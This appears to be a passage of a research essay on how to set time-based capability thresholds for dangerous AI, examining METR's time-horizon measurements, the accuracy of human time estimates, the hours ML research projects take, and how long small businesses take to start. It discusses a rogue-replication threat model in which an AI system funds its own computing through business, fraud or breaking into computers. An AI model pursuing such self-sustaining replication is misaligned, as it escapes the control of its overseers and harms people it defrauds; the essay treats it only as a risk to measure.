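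METR excluded HCAST attempts that used forbidden AI tools, but it let RE-Bench baseliners use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which analyzes a different benchmark and takes a researcher without AI as its reference, points out that people finish sooner with AI help, which lowers any given model's measured horizon. RE-Bench fixes the time, so AI help instead raises the score a model has to match, which also makes the model look less capable.

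Baseliners' access to AI mattered little when the tools were weak, but it would matter a great deal now, because Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least three of the five RE-Bench tasks in METR's current set on every run. A baseliner with access to it could hand over most of the job, and the recorded time would depend mainly on the year METR ran the test. A duration threshold therefore has to refer to people working without AI, and such people are becoming hard to recruit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up to its study of open-source developers in which some refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. Many also ran several AI agents at once, so it is unclear how long each task took.

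### Where the timing runs out

Timed tasks are scarcest at the lengths that matter most for a threshold. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the number that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five.

The five tasks in question are probably the RE-Bench tasks, since the enlarged set contains exactly five of them, all with a fixed length of eight hours. If so, METR has not measured how long people need to finish any task of eight hours or more. Its pay rules made such measurements unlikely anyway, because contractors earned nothing after the eighth hour and so had little reason to continue.

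Rein said long tasks are hard to time because they need people with more specialised skills, who cost more, and because those people fail at them more often. From rough memory, he put the cost of timing people on HCAST somewhere between tens of thousands and low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He expected cost to become a serious obstacle once tasks take weeks or months.

A simple calculation supports his view. Kwa and colleagues put the cost of a human expert at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's salary. At that rate, one attempt at a month-long task costs about $24,000. If half of the attempts succeed, METR would need six attempts to get three successes, which would take about 1,000 hours and cost $144,000. Ten such tasks would cost over $1.4 million and take about four times as many hours as all the timing in the original paper. The total would be lower if some people gave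 up early and higher if the tasks required scarce specialists. An AI company or a government could easily afford this, but it is a lot for a nonprofit to spend on one part of a benchmark.

Even with enough money, each baseliner would have to be free for a month and willing to work without AI. Someone would also have to judge the results, because a program can rarely tell whether a large, open-ended project has succeeded. In the pull-request experiment, two contractors' scores for the same work correlated at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers. The best judges of a month-long project would therefore be the people who know it well, and their time is expensive too. Rein mentioned one alternative, which is to collect tasks from work that people have already done. This avoids paying for the work again but gives up control over how people recorded their hours.

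### Why a reliable trend does not give a reliable threshold

Many of these problems have little effect on METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving. Kwa and colleagues tested this 10,000 times by multiplying each task length by a random factor drawn from the actual variation in baseliners' times. Their forecast date for a one-month horizon hardly changed. Task lengths in the set span a factor of roughly 10,000, so random errors of a factor of two or three in individual lengths barely change the slope of the trend line. An error that multiplies every recorded time by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same.

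METR's example started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and reached a one-month horizon after 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would take 0.6 years more, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years more. The speed of the trend therefore deserves most of a forecaster's effort, and METR was right to concentrate on it.

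A duration threshold depends on the level of the time horizon rather than its trend, because a developer has to decide whether a particular model has reached N. The level has been much less stable. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. Random errors in task lengths can also bias the level. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by around 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Kwa and colleagues had expected the lengths of long tasks to be underestimated, because failed human attempts were left out, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

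The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* illustrates the same contrast with a different measure, which compares AI results with those of METR's baseliners. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, but the predicted date for reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026.

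An error that all of METR's task lengths share cancels out when comparing two AI models, but not when comparing a model with N, unless N comes from the same kind of people working under the same conditions. At a doubling time of four months, a threefold mismatch shifts the estimated date of crossing the threshold by a little over six months. That is a small error in a forecast for 2030, but it is as long as the period that METR's safety judgement on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered.

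The trend is also robust only against errors that depend weakly on task length or not at all. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that if METR consistently over- or underestimates how long its long tasks take, most of which nobody has timed, it could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The new task set already shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Any extrapolation from recent models to tasks that take a working month relies heavily on those untimed tasks.

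## Expert estimates for projects too long to time

When METR has no successful human attempt at a task, the person who wrote the task, or a colleague who knows it well, forecasts how long an expert would need. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 61% of people's attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded, but only 110 of the 189 tasks had at least one success. The times for the other 79 are forecasts, as are the times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's enlarged set.

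Nobody can check these forecasts directly, because nobody has carried out the projects. The evidence on how accurate such forecasts are comes from shorter tasks for which researchers have both an estimate and an actual time.

### Estimates compared with actual times

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' time estimates with actual working times, using a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The experts who wrote the tasks estimated how long a professional would need for each in the real world. Other experts, who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks, then did 96 of them from scratch. They took an average of 1.37 hours, compared with an average estimate of 1.70 hours for the same 96 tasks.

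The paper calls this an overestimate of 0.45 hours, or 33%, but the difference between 1.70 and 1.37 is 0.33 hours (20 minutes), or 24% of the actual time. The 0.45 figure seems to come from subtracting 1.37 from 1.82, the average estimate for all 480 tasks. That compares the actual time for one set of tasks with the estimated time for a larger set.

An average error of 24% is small compared with the differences between individual workers, which often reach a factor of two or three. But large errors in opposite directions could cancel out, and Vidgen and colleagues do not report how far off individual estimates were. The estimates may have been too long because the task writers pictured a normal working day, whereas the benchmark supplies every file the worker needs and usually asks for only a short written answer.

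Experts' estimates for longer financial tasks were too low rather than too high. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional who had helped design the tasks estimated that they would take 8 to 16 hours each, averaging 12.5. The analysts who did them took 6.5 to 35 hours, averaging over 18. The estimates were therefore about 31% below the actual time. Correcting them would mean multiplying by at least 1.44, compared with 0.81 for the APEX-Agents estimates.

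Part of the FrontierFinance error came from how the researchers ran the tasks. The estimator had imagined someone working efficiently in a familiar way, but the analysts had to follow an outside marking scheme, which slowed them down. Some tasks also required slides or very detailed forecasts, which took time without making the financial model any harder. These are reasons to doubt that 1.44 applies elsewhere. But real projects also involve presentations and other people's rules, and an estimator who thinks only about the core work will leave them out.

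The third comparison uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Annotators sorted the problems into four groups by how long they thought each would take: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the annotators underestimated how long METR's contractors take on the easiest problems.

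The difference may come from the annotators' instructions rather than from a mistake. They were told to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, but METR's contractors start without that knowledge. In METR's own repository, getting to know the code seemed to add a fairly fixed amount of time, so the estimates would be off by the largest percentage for the quickest fixes.

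Underestimating the time for short tasks more than for long ones also makes AI progress look faster than it is, because it shortens the measured horizons of weak models, which solve mostly easy problems, more than those of strong ones. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over a similar period, and they think the annotators' time estimates may explain part of the gap.

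### The planning fallacy and software projects

Psychologists call this kind of error the planning fallacy. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer in the past. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked university students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. When asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted 49 days on average, which was still too short.

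These figures are in calendar time, and a student who works exactly the planned number of hours can still finish three weeks late. A duration threshold is in working hours, so the thesis result is weak evidence of how far off an estimate of N would be.

The same paper also found that people tended to overestimate how long someone else would take. Estimators of dangerous projects are also predicting someone else's time, that of a hypothetical expert, and have no plan of their own to be optimistic about. The APEX-Agents estimates fit this finding, but the FrontierFinance estimates, which were also about other people's work, do not.

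Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (2003) found that 60–80% of software projects overran their estimated effort or schedule, and that the average overrun was about 30–40%. That average is close to the FrontierFinance error, although these projects were far longer than 18 hours. However, companies often make estimates to win a contract or get a budget approved, which rewards low figures. Underestimated projects are also more likely to go ahead. Neither bias applies to a researcher estimating the length of a test task.

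Estimates also vary a great deal at random. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had software professionals estimate some tasks twice, weeks apart, without telling them that any were repeated. The two estimates by the same person differed by 71% on average. Averaging several people's estimates reduces this random error, but not a bias they all share.

A threshold of one month is far longer than any of the timed tasks, so it matters whether the bias grows with the length of the project. It appears to, since the estimates were too long for the 1.4-hour professional tasks and too short for the 18-hour financial ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested people on small questions, such as which colour results from mixing white and black. Without AI help, their time predictions were about right overall but too long for the easy versions. The easiest SWE-bench problems don't fit this pattern,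 because the estimates for them were too short.

Studies of past projects also do not show that percentage overruns grow with project size, according to *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?* (Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, 2012). Studies that sort projects by actual cost find that large projects overrun more, while studies that sort by estimated cost find no such increase, or even the reverse. This difference can arise purely by chance. Projects that went badly end up among the most expensive, so sorting by actual cost puts more overruns in the "large" group. Sorting by estimated cost puts more projects with pessimistic estimates in that group, and these are less likely to overrun.

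### Inferring human time from AI results

Because timing people is expensive, researchers have looked for substitutes. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, infer how long a task takes people from which AI models can do it. They start with a formula from educational testing:

success probability = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. As in METR's formula, σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimate θ, b and a from a large table of successes and failures, without using any human times. They then fit a straight line between b and the logarithm of human time for METR's tasks, which do have human times. Difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much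 human time. The line then gives an estimated human time for any other task that enough models have attempted.

The main test of this method was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from competitions that recorded how long the first successful solution took. For 92.3% of the challenges, the inferred time was between half and double the recorded one. The R² was only 0.45, so the method is much better at estimating the rough scale of a challenge than at ranking challenges by length. Its estimates also matched the time groups in SWE-bench Verified better than those from the simpler methods Liu and colleagues tried, but those groups are themselves estimates.

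A more basic problem with inferring a threshold this way is that the method cannot reliably estimate the length of a dangerous project that is beyond every current AI system. The researchers had to leave out Cybench challenges that no model solved, because the formula cannot reliably estimate their difficulty. By the time the method could estimate the dangerous project's length, some AI systems would already be succeeding at it, and the warning would come too late.

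One could extend the line to longer tasks, but small errors in its slope would then matter a lot. On this line, each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. Suppose the line is exactly right at eight hours and puts a harder task at 167 hours. If the true multiplier were 2.0, that task would take 106 hours, and if it were 2.5, about 243.

BRIDGE also gives a doubling time of about six months for AI time horizons, close to METR's original estimate of seven. BRIDGE's scale of hours comes from METR's tasks, so this result is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues present it as independent. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, BRIDGE's would be too.

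### Asking a language model

A cheaper approach is to ask a language model how long a person would need for the task. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, giving them the full task description and some examples with known times. On Cybench, both models ranked the challenges roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their answers fell in too narrow a range to separate the longer problems well. Multiplying the answers by a constant might correct the overestimates on Cybench, but it would not fix the poor separation on SWE-bench Verified.

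Language models are also poor at predicting how long their own work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three AI agents to forecast their running time on 222 tasks, then let them work without a time limit. The forecasts were too long on 83% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The typical error was a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. People usually underestimate how long their own work will take. These results are a reason to be cautious about the models' sense of duration, although they do not directly test how well the models estimate human time.

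In an earlier part of the project, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 how long "a skilled human professional" would need. Their answers were about three and four times as long as their forecasts for themselves. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, Fable 5 gave 240,000 minutes and Sol gave 250,000, which are both about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work.

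The estimates agree closely, but nobody timed a person on the project to check them. The models' answers sometimes named the person who originally did the work, so their estimates may have been based on the history of a well-known program rather than the difficulty of the task. If so, there would be little basis for similar estimates of projects with no public history, which probably include a covert AI-run business or a major cyberattack.

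### Reading time from edit logs

Researchers can also work out how long a task took from records of past work, instead of guessing. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of office tasks, such as making a slide deck from web research, and calculated human times from the edit histories of finished documents. Google Drive records edits at intervals of about three minutes. The researchers treated any gap of more than an hour as a break and added up the remaining stretches of work. Across 22 tasks, the times ranged from 24 minutes to 18.8 hours, with a median of 2.3 hours and a mean of 3.8 hours.

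The one-hour rule can make these times too long or too short. It counts a 50-minute lunch as work but leaves out 70 minutes of reading between edits, as well as any reading before the first edit. The people who made the documents also used them to debug the programs that score the AI agents, which may have added hours that an ordinary worker would not need. The two longest tasks, a product comparison and a reference list, make up almost two fifths of the total. Without them, the mean would fall to about 2.6 hours.

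Gill and colleagues do not report checking these times against a stopwatch. Such a check would be easy on short tasks and worth doing, because edit logs are one of the few methods that could work for a project of a month or more. Many software projects already keep a dated record of every change.

### Why no single correction factor works

Suppose an expert estimates that a dangerous project would take 167 hours. If the expert overestimates as the APEX-Agents task writers did, the project would actually take about 135 hours. If the estimate is too low by the same proportion as in FrontierFinance, the project would take at least 240 hours. With the average overrun for software projects, it would take between 217 and 234 hours. Most of these comparisons suggest underestimation, but each involves something that may not apply to dangerous projects, such as an unfamiliar marking scheme or pressure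 to win a contract.

If N overestimates the project's length, an AI may be able to carry out the project before anyone tightens the safeguards, while an underestimate brings the safeguards in earlier than necessary. Overestimating METR's task lengths has the opposite effect, because it makes an AI's horizon look longer and triggers the threshold sooner.

If one group estimated both the dangerous project and the long test tasks, a bias shared by both sets of estimates would cancel out. Including some timed tasks would show how far off the group's estimates usually are. This approach would cost far less than paying experts to work for a month, but it wouldn't show whether people who are accurate about a two-day task are also accurate about a two-month one.

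## How long a machine learning research project takes

Machine learning research is the only activity on METR's list of dangers that thousands of people already do openly, so a threshold for AI R&D automation could in principle be based on records of real projects. But researchers seldom publish how many hours a paper took. The best timing data cover only part of a project, and most figures for whole projects are estimates or come from one person.

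### From a supplied idea to a short paper

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether research ideas written by a language model hold up once someone carries them out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea, written either by an expert or by the model. All the ideas concerned natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. The work took 103 hours on average, about 60% of a working month.

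Those hours include building, running experiments, analyzing results and writing, but not choosing the question. The ideas were also meant to be feasible within three months, and Si and colleagues did not let anyone change the core method, which ruled out much of the backtracking in ordinary research. They stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method.

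The pay scheme may have lengthened the recorded times. Si and colleagues paid $20 per hour worked, plus a bonus for finishing, whereas METR pays its contractors extra for speed. The participants otherwise resembled METR's. They had published about 15 papers on average but were only moderately familiar with the topic of their idea.

Reviewers gave the resulting papers modest scores, averaging 4.0 out of 10 overall for projects based on experts' ideas and 3.4 for those based on the model's. Several participants later developed their projects into submissions, but the 103 hours don't include that extra work.

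### Replicating a published paper

In a replication, someone else has already chosen the question and found the answer. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent or person can write all the code from scratch and reproduce the results of 20 papers presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Starace and colleagues worked with the original authors to split the papers into 8,316 requirements, weighted by importance. They think each replication would take an expert at least several days.

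The human baseline came from eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They made three attempts at each of four of the papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model was ahead early on but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours.

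The 48 hours therefore covered less than half of a replication. A full one would take 116 hours at the same average pace, but the requirements are weighted by importance, not effort, and the remaining ones could be the hardest. The 48 hours overstate the human work because they include time when experiments ran unattended. However, participants could use AI assistants, and taking the best of three attempts makes the typical researcher look faster.

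Agents have since improved. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that two versions of an agent called AiScientist scored 57% and 61% on one of the 20 papers. The human comparison is still the one from 2025, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, found no newer one.

A much larger set of replications has dates but no hours. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), Raff worked out start and end dates for 90 machine learning papers that Raff had reproduced over several years. The median time from start to end was 53.5 days and the mean was 218.8 days. The longest replication in the original study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), took 4.5 years. Raff worked on the papers on and off, sometimes several at once, so nobody can convert these dates into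 working time. They do show that replication times vary widely even when the same person does all the work. Clearly written papers took Raff much less time, so the length of a replication depends partly on how well the original paper explains the work.

### Hours for each stage

*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) gives the most complete breakdown by stage. The researchers built an AI system that looks for signs of disease in data from wearable devices, then asked reviewers how many days of work the same study would take by hand. The 34 answers averaged 37 days, or 296 hours at eight hours a day, and ranged from 5 to 90 days. Some of this range may reflect real differences between the datasets, but nobody did the work by hand to check.

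Two people kept records of their own projects. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes one of these projects, a study of AI-generated exam questions that took a researcher about 80 hours over ten days. The researcher spent more than half of that time building and running the software. AI did much of the work, so the 80 hours are a poor guide to how long an unaided person would need.

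The other record, *A PhD, in Data (Part 1)* (2026), covers a whole doctorate in computational materials science, which included some machine learning. Its writer estimated the length of each task when planning it and later added up the estimates. By this count, a first-author paper took about 800 hours over about 30 months. The writer guesses that writing took one hour for every three of research, which would make 200 hours of writing per paper. These hours were planned rather than clocked, so they could be too low because of the planning fallacy, and they leave out the co-authors' work.

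A project that has to pass review also depends on the reviewers' time, although they are usually not the people doing the project. Si and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review, and each project received about four reviews, for a total of 3.7 hours. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) assumes two hours per review and three reviews per paper at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference.

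The table converts days into hours at eight hours a day. Its rows come from different projects, so they do not add up to the length of any one project.

| Stage | Human hours | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which question to pursue | None | No timing or estimate |
| Defining the chosen question | 8 | Approximate record of one AI-assisted project |
| Reading earlier work | 53 | Reviewers' estimates for the wearable-data study |
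| Collecting and preparing data | 10 to 57 | Record of the AI-assisted project; reviewers' estimates |
| Building and running experiments | 42 to 93 | Record of the AI-assisted project; reviewers' estimates |
| Interpreting results | 33 | Reviewers' estimates |
| Writing | 62 to 200 | Reviewers' estimates; one student's guess |
| Building, experiments, analysis and writing together | 103 | Recorded hours of 43 researchers in the study by Si and colleagues |
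| Review by others | 3.7 to 6 | Reported review times; an assumption |
| Revising after review | None | No timing or estimate |

The most serious gap for setting a threshold is the lack of a figure for how long it takes to choose a question. A researcher may think of a question in an afternoon after years of learning which questions lead nowhere, and it isn't clear how many of those years count as part of the project. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of AI benchmarks, which mainly test software engineering rather than generating and ranking ideas.

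A better list of tasks would help, but it would not show how long each task takes. The research group Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. The ratings do not measure how much of a researcher's week each task takes, so AI that fully automated half the tasks could save most of the working hours or very few of them.

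### How the boundary changes the total

The total depends on where the project starts and what counts as finishing it. A weak paper that still meets the format of research is near the bottom of the range. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested an early system that generates papers automatically. The system needed about 3.5 hours of human help per manuscript, mostly from an undergraduate, which was 3 to 11 times faster than a human researcher by the paper's estimate. A person would therefore need about 10 to 40 hours for a manuscript of similar quality.

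The 103 hours that Si and colleagues recorded are a reasonable guide to how long a workshop paper takes once its idea is settled, since workshop papers are often short. A full conference paper usually requires more experiments and comparisons with earlier methods. No comparable timing exists for a conference paper, and the materials science student's 800 hours are only a rough substitute from a neighbouring field.

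Failed projects add to the time each successful paper takes. The student spent 60% of all recorded time on research that led to a manuscript and 5% on research that never did. Dividing the abandoned work among the successful papers adds one twelfth to each, which raises 800 hours to about 870. The student was surprised that the share of abandoned work was so small, and it is probably larger for more speculative research. If only one in four projects like those in Si and colleagues' study led to a publishable paper, each such paper would take 412 hours, before any work to improve it.

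| Boundary of the project | Human hours | Working months | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality manuscript | 10–40 | 0.1–0.2 | Inferred from a judgement about speed |
| Replication, 41% complete | 48 | 0.3 | Includes unattended computing and AI help |
| Four-page paper from a supplied idea | 103 | 0.6 | Leaves out the choice of question |
| Data-analysis study | 296 | 1.8 | Estimates that range from 40 to 720 hours |
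| First-author paper | 800 | 4.8 | One student, planned hours, another field |
| First-author paper with its share of abandoned work | About 870 | 5.2 | The same student |
| Improvement to the training of a leading AI model | Unknown | Unknown | No published hours |

The last row matters most for AI R&D automation, because improvements in training would make the next model more capable. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then integrate it into a main training run. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process, but gives no hours for any of them.

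OpenAI has also claimed that its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page safety document for the release does not mention this contribution. Even if the claim is accurate, a saving of several weeks doesn't show how long the whole job takes or how many people would have done it.

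### Why eight-hour research tasks are fragments

The eight-hour tasks in RE-Bench are close to everyday research engineering, but someone else has already chosen the problem, set up the computers and decided how to measure success. On most of the tasks, the worker can run a scoring program at any time to see whether a change helped.

A researcher running a whole project to make a model more honest must decide what counts as honesty, find or build a dataset that captures it, and notice if the model has merely learned to sound cautious. If the score goes up, the researcher may still not know whether the model is more honest or the measure is poor. These decisions may take few hours, but a mistake in one of them can waste the hours spent on the rest of the project.

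A 103-hour project is equal in length to about 13 eight-hour tasks. If the chances of success were independent and one failure ruined the project, an agent with a 90% chance of succeeding at each task would complete all 13 about a quarter of the time. The success rate would be higher for a good researcher, who notices a failure and tries something else, and could be lower for a poor one, who may correctly complete 13 tasks that do not answer the research question.

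### Trials of agents on whole projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave agents the research questions from two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Members of the original teams then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

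The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, rented processors for experiments, and access to the web. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. Most of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

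The research itself was poor. The reviewers scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with ideas similar to those of the human teams, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers never recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded to criticism by adding caveats rather than changing the research.

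Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own ways of answering the question. These biases could explain a harsh score for a borderline paper, but they probably don't explain these results, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had a similar result.

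Kirgis and colleagues conclude that current models cannot solve open-ended AI research questions that take weeks. The agents clearly failed, but the trial does not show that the projects' length was the cause. The human teams worked for months, though Kirgis and colleagues do not report their hours, and no human team had only six days. Both agents used less than half of their budget for AI models and abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They seem to have failed at judging evidence and changing direction, which a much shorter project could also require. METR found that its staff could use none of the evaluations that models designed, which suggests a similar weakness.

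Other AI systems have had papers accepted. Kirgis and colleagues report that one of three papers the AI Scientist-v2 system submitted to a 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold, and that the main ACL conference accepted a paper from a system called Zochi, which humans helped prepare. Acceptance is weak evidence of reliable research ability, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because acceptance is partly luck. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another study in which only 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers found invented or unsupported claims in some of those 10.

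OpenAI's internal figures cover shorter tasks. Between January and July 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. If the same share applied to the 35% success rate that OpenAI reported in October, agents would have completed fewer than 18% of such tasks without help. Some people may have intervened only because they changed their minds, so some of the tasks in which they intervened could have succeeded anyway.

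The hours in OpenAI's figures are also estimates, made by an AI system that classifies the sessions. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which makes sense for calculating a success rate but probably removes many of the open-ended tasks that matter most here. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

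Later trials have mostly given agents more direction than Kirgis and colleagues did. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research objective, raw data and guidance on methods, and asked them to repeat the data analysis of 20 published biology studies. The best model reproduced 48% of the required results well enough to preserve their scientific meaning. Koch and colleagues say that even full success would not show that agents can decide which questions or analyses are worth pursuing. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open scientific problems, also gives agents direction, supplied by an author of the original paper.

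### Whether a research project can anchor a threshold

"A research project" is too vague to set N, because a company could use the phrase for either a short project or a much longer one. The four-page paper took 103 hours, and the student's full paper took about 870, including its share of abandoned work. If the 50% time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it would reach 103 hours in spring 2027 and 870 hours about a year later.

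A threshold based on a named kind of project works better if it also specifies what the worker is given, how much the worker already knows, and who decides whether the result is good enough. The only such project with reasonable data on how long it takes is a short language-processing paper, written from a supplied idea by a researcher who knows the field. This project could serve as an early warning, but AI would reach the threshold too soon for it to be a good measure of the danger, because the project leaves out the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial lacked.

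AI companies could produce a more relevant figure by recording the hours spent on their own attempts to improve training, including failed ones. Chan and colleagues already recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, though their aim is to measure automation and its effect on human oversight. Because the recorded work would now include a great deal of AI help, companies would have to estimate the unaided human time or reconstruct it from older projects.

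Once a company has defined a project precisely, it can also give that project to an agent and see whether the agent succeeds, as Kirgis and colleagues did. The company then doesn't need to know how long the project takes a human to judge that agent, although the human time still helps forecast when later agents might succeed. Direct tests take a lot of work, since each needs an unpublished question and days of work from experts who know the answer. That is the main practical reason to keep using a duration, but a company that does so still needs to run some whole projects to check whether the duration predicts agents' success on them.

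## How long it takes to start and run a small online business

Under METR's definition, rogue replication requires an AI system to keep itself supplied with computing power. Unless it stole that computing power, it would need an income every month for as long as it ran.

A rogue system could sell goods or services honestly, take freelance work, defraud people, or break into other people's computers and run on them. It could also combine these, for example by using money from fraud to rent servers. Honest business is easier to study because researchers have surveyed thousands of people who attempted it. The hours those people worked leave out some of what a rogue system would have to do, such as hiding its identity from banks and fraud investigators.

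### Hours before a business is established

The most detailed data come from the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics (PSED), a US survey that began in 1998. According to *New Firm Creation in the United States* (Reynolds, 2007), its researchers screened 64,000 adults to find people trying to start a business, then interviewed them four times over about five years. Official statistics usually miss these people because most have no employees and many have no sales.

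*A Conversation with 590 Nascent Entrepreneurs* (Campbell and De Nardi, 2007) reports how many hours the entrepreneurs had worked on their businesses by the first interview. The interviewers had already excluded businesses that earned enough to pay their owners, so everyone in the table was still starting up.

| Share of start-ups at or below this figure | Hours so far, one founder | Hours so far, all partners together |
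|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 80 |
| 20% | 60 | 160 |
| 50% | 455 | 800 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 4,450 |

METR's working month of 167 hours falls between the 30th and 40th percentiles for solo founders, so nearly two thirds of them had not finished after a month of work. Ngo listed founding a startup as a one-month task, but a month looks too short for a typical small business, let alone an ambitious one.

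Campbell and De Nardi also suggest a way to estimate how long the whole process takes. Suppose every start-up takes exactly x years and people begin at a steady rate. A survey on any one day then finds people spread evenly across all stages, so the average time since they had the idea is x/2 and the standard deviation is x/√12. Campbell and De Nardi excluded everyone who had the idea more than five years earlier. The remaining men averaged 2 years and the women 1.7, so x is about 4 years for men and 3.4 for women. The predicted standard deviations are 1.15 and 0.98 years, and the actual ones were 1.3 and 1.2. This is a fairly close match, though the five-year cutoff limits how much the times can vary.

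By the same reasoning, the median solo founder would be about halfway through at 455 hours, and the whole start-up would take about 910 hours, or five and a half working months.

This estimate is probably too high for online businesses, because a one-day survey includes slow start-ups more often than fast ones. If equal numbers of people began one-month and twelve-month start-ups every month, the survey would include twelve slow ones for every fast one. Campbell and De Nardi suspect that this is why so few people in the sample were starting business-service firms, which need little preparation. Most were opening restaurants or shops, or offering services in health or education, and almost none were starting a computer programming firm. Opening an online shop also took much more technical work in 1998 than it does now.

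The solo founders in the survey resemble online sellers in some ways. *Expected Costs of Startup Ventures* (2003), a study by Blade Consulting Corporation for the US Small Business Administration, found that 73% of the 388 solo founders worked from home. The median founder had invested $2,000 and expected to need $6,000 before the business could support itself. Their businesses were small in the sense that matters for rogue replication, even if few were online.

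Calendar time is a much less useful measure than hours worked. The median founder had been thinking about the business for 2.1 years, but the median solo founder had averaged only four hours of work a week over that period, and about half of all founders had full-time jobs elsewhere. At 35 hours a week, 455 hours of work would take 13 weeks. An AI system would not have to fit the work around another job, but it would still have to wait for suppliers, customers and banks.

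Some start-ups are much faster. *New Firm Gestation* (Miller and Reynolds, 1992) found that 20% of new firms took one month to start, 90% took three years or less, and the slowest took ten years. One person on a normal schedule works about 167 hours in a month, so that much work may be enough to start the fastest fifth of firms. A simple online business could well be among them, but a threshold based on the fastest fifth would give a very different amount of warning from one based on the median.

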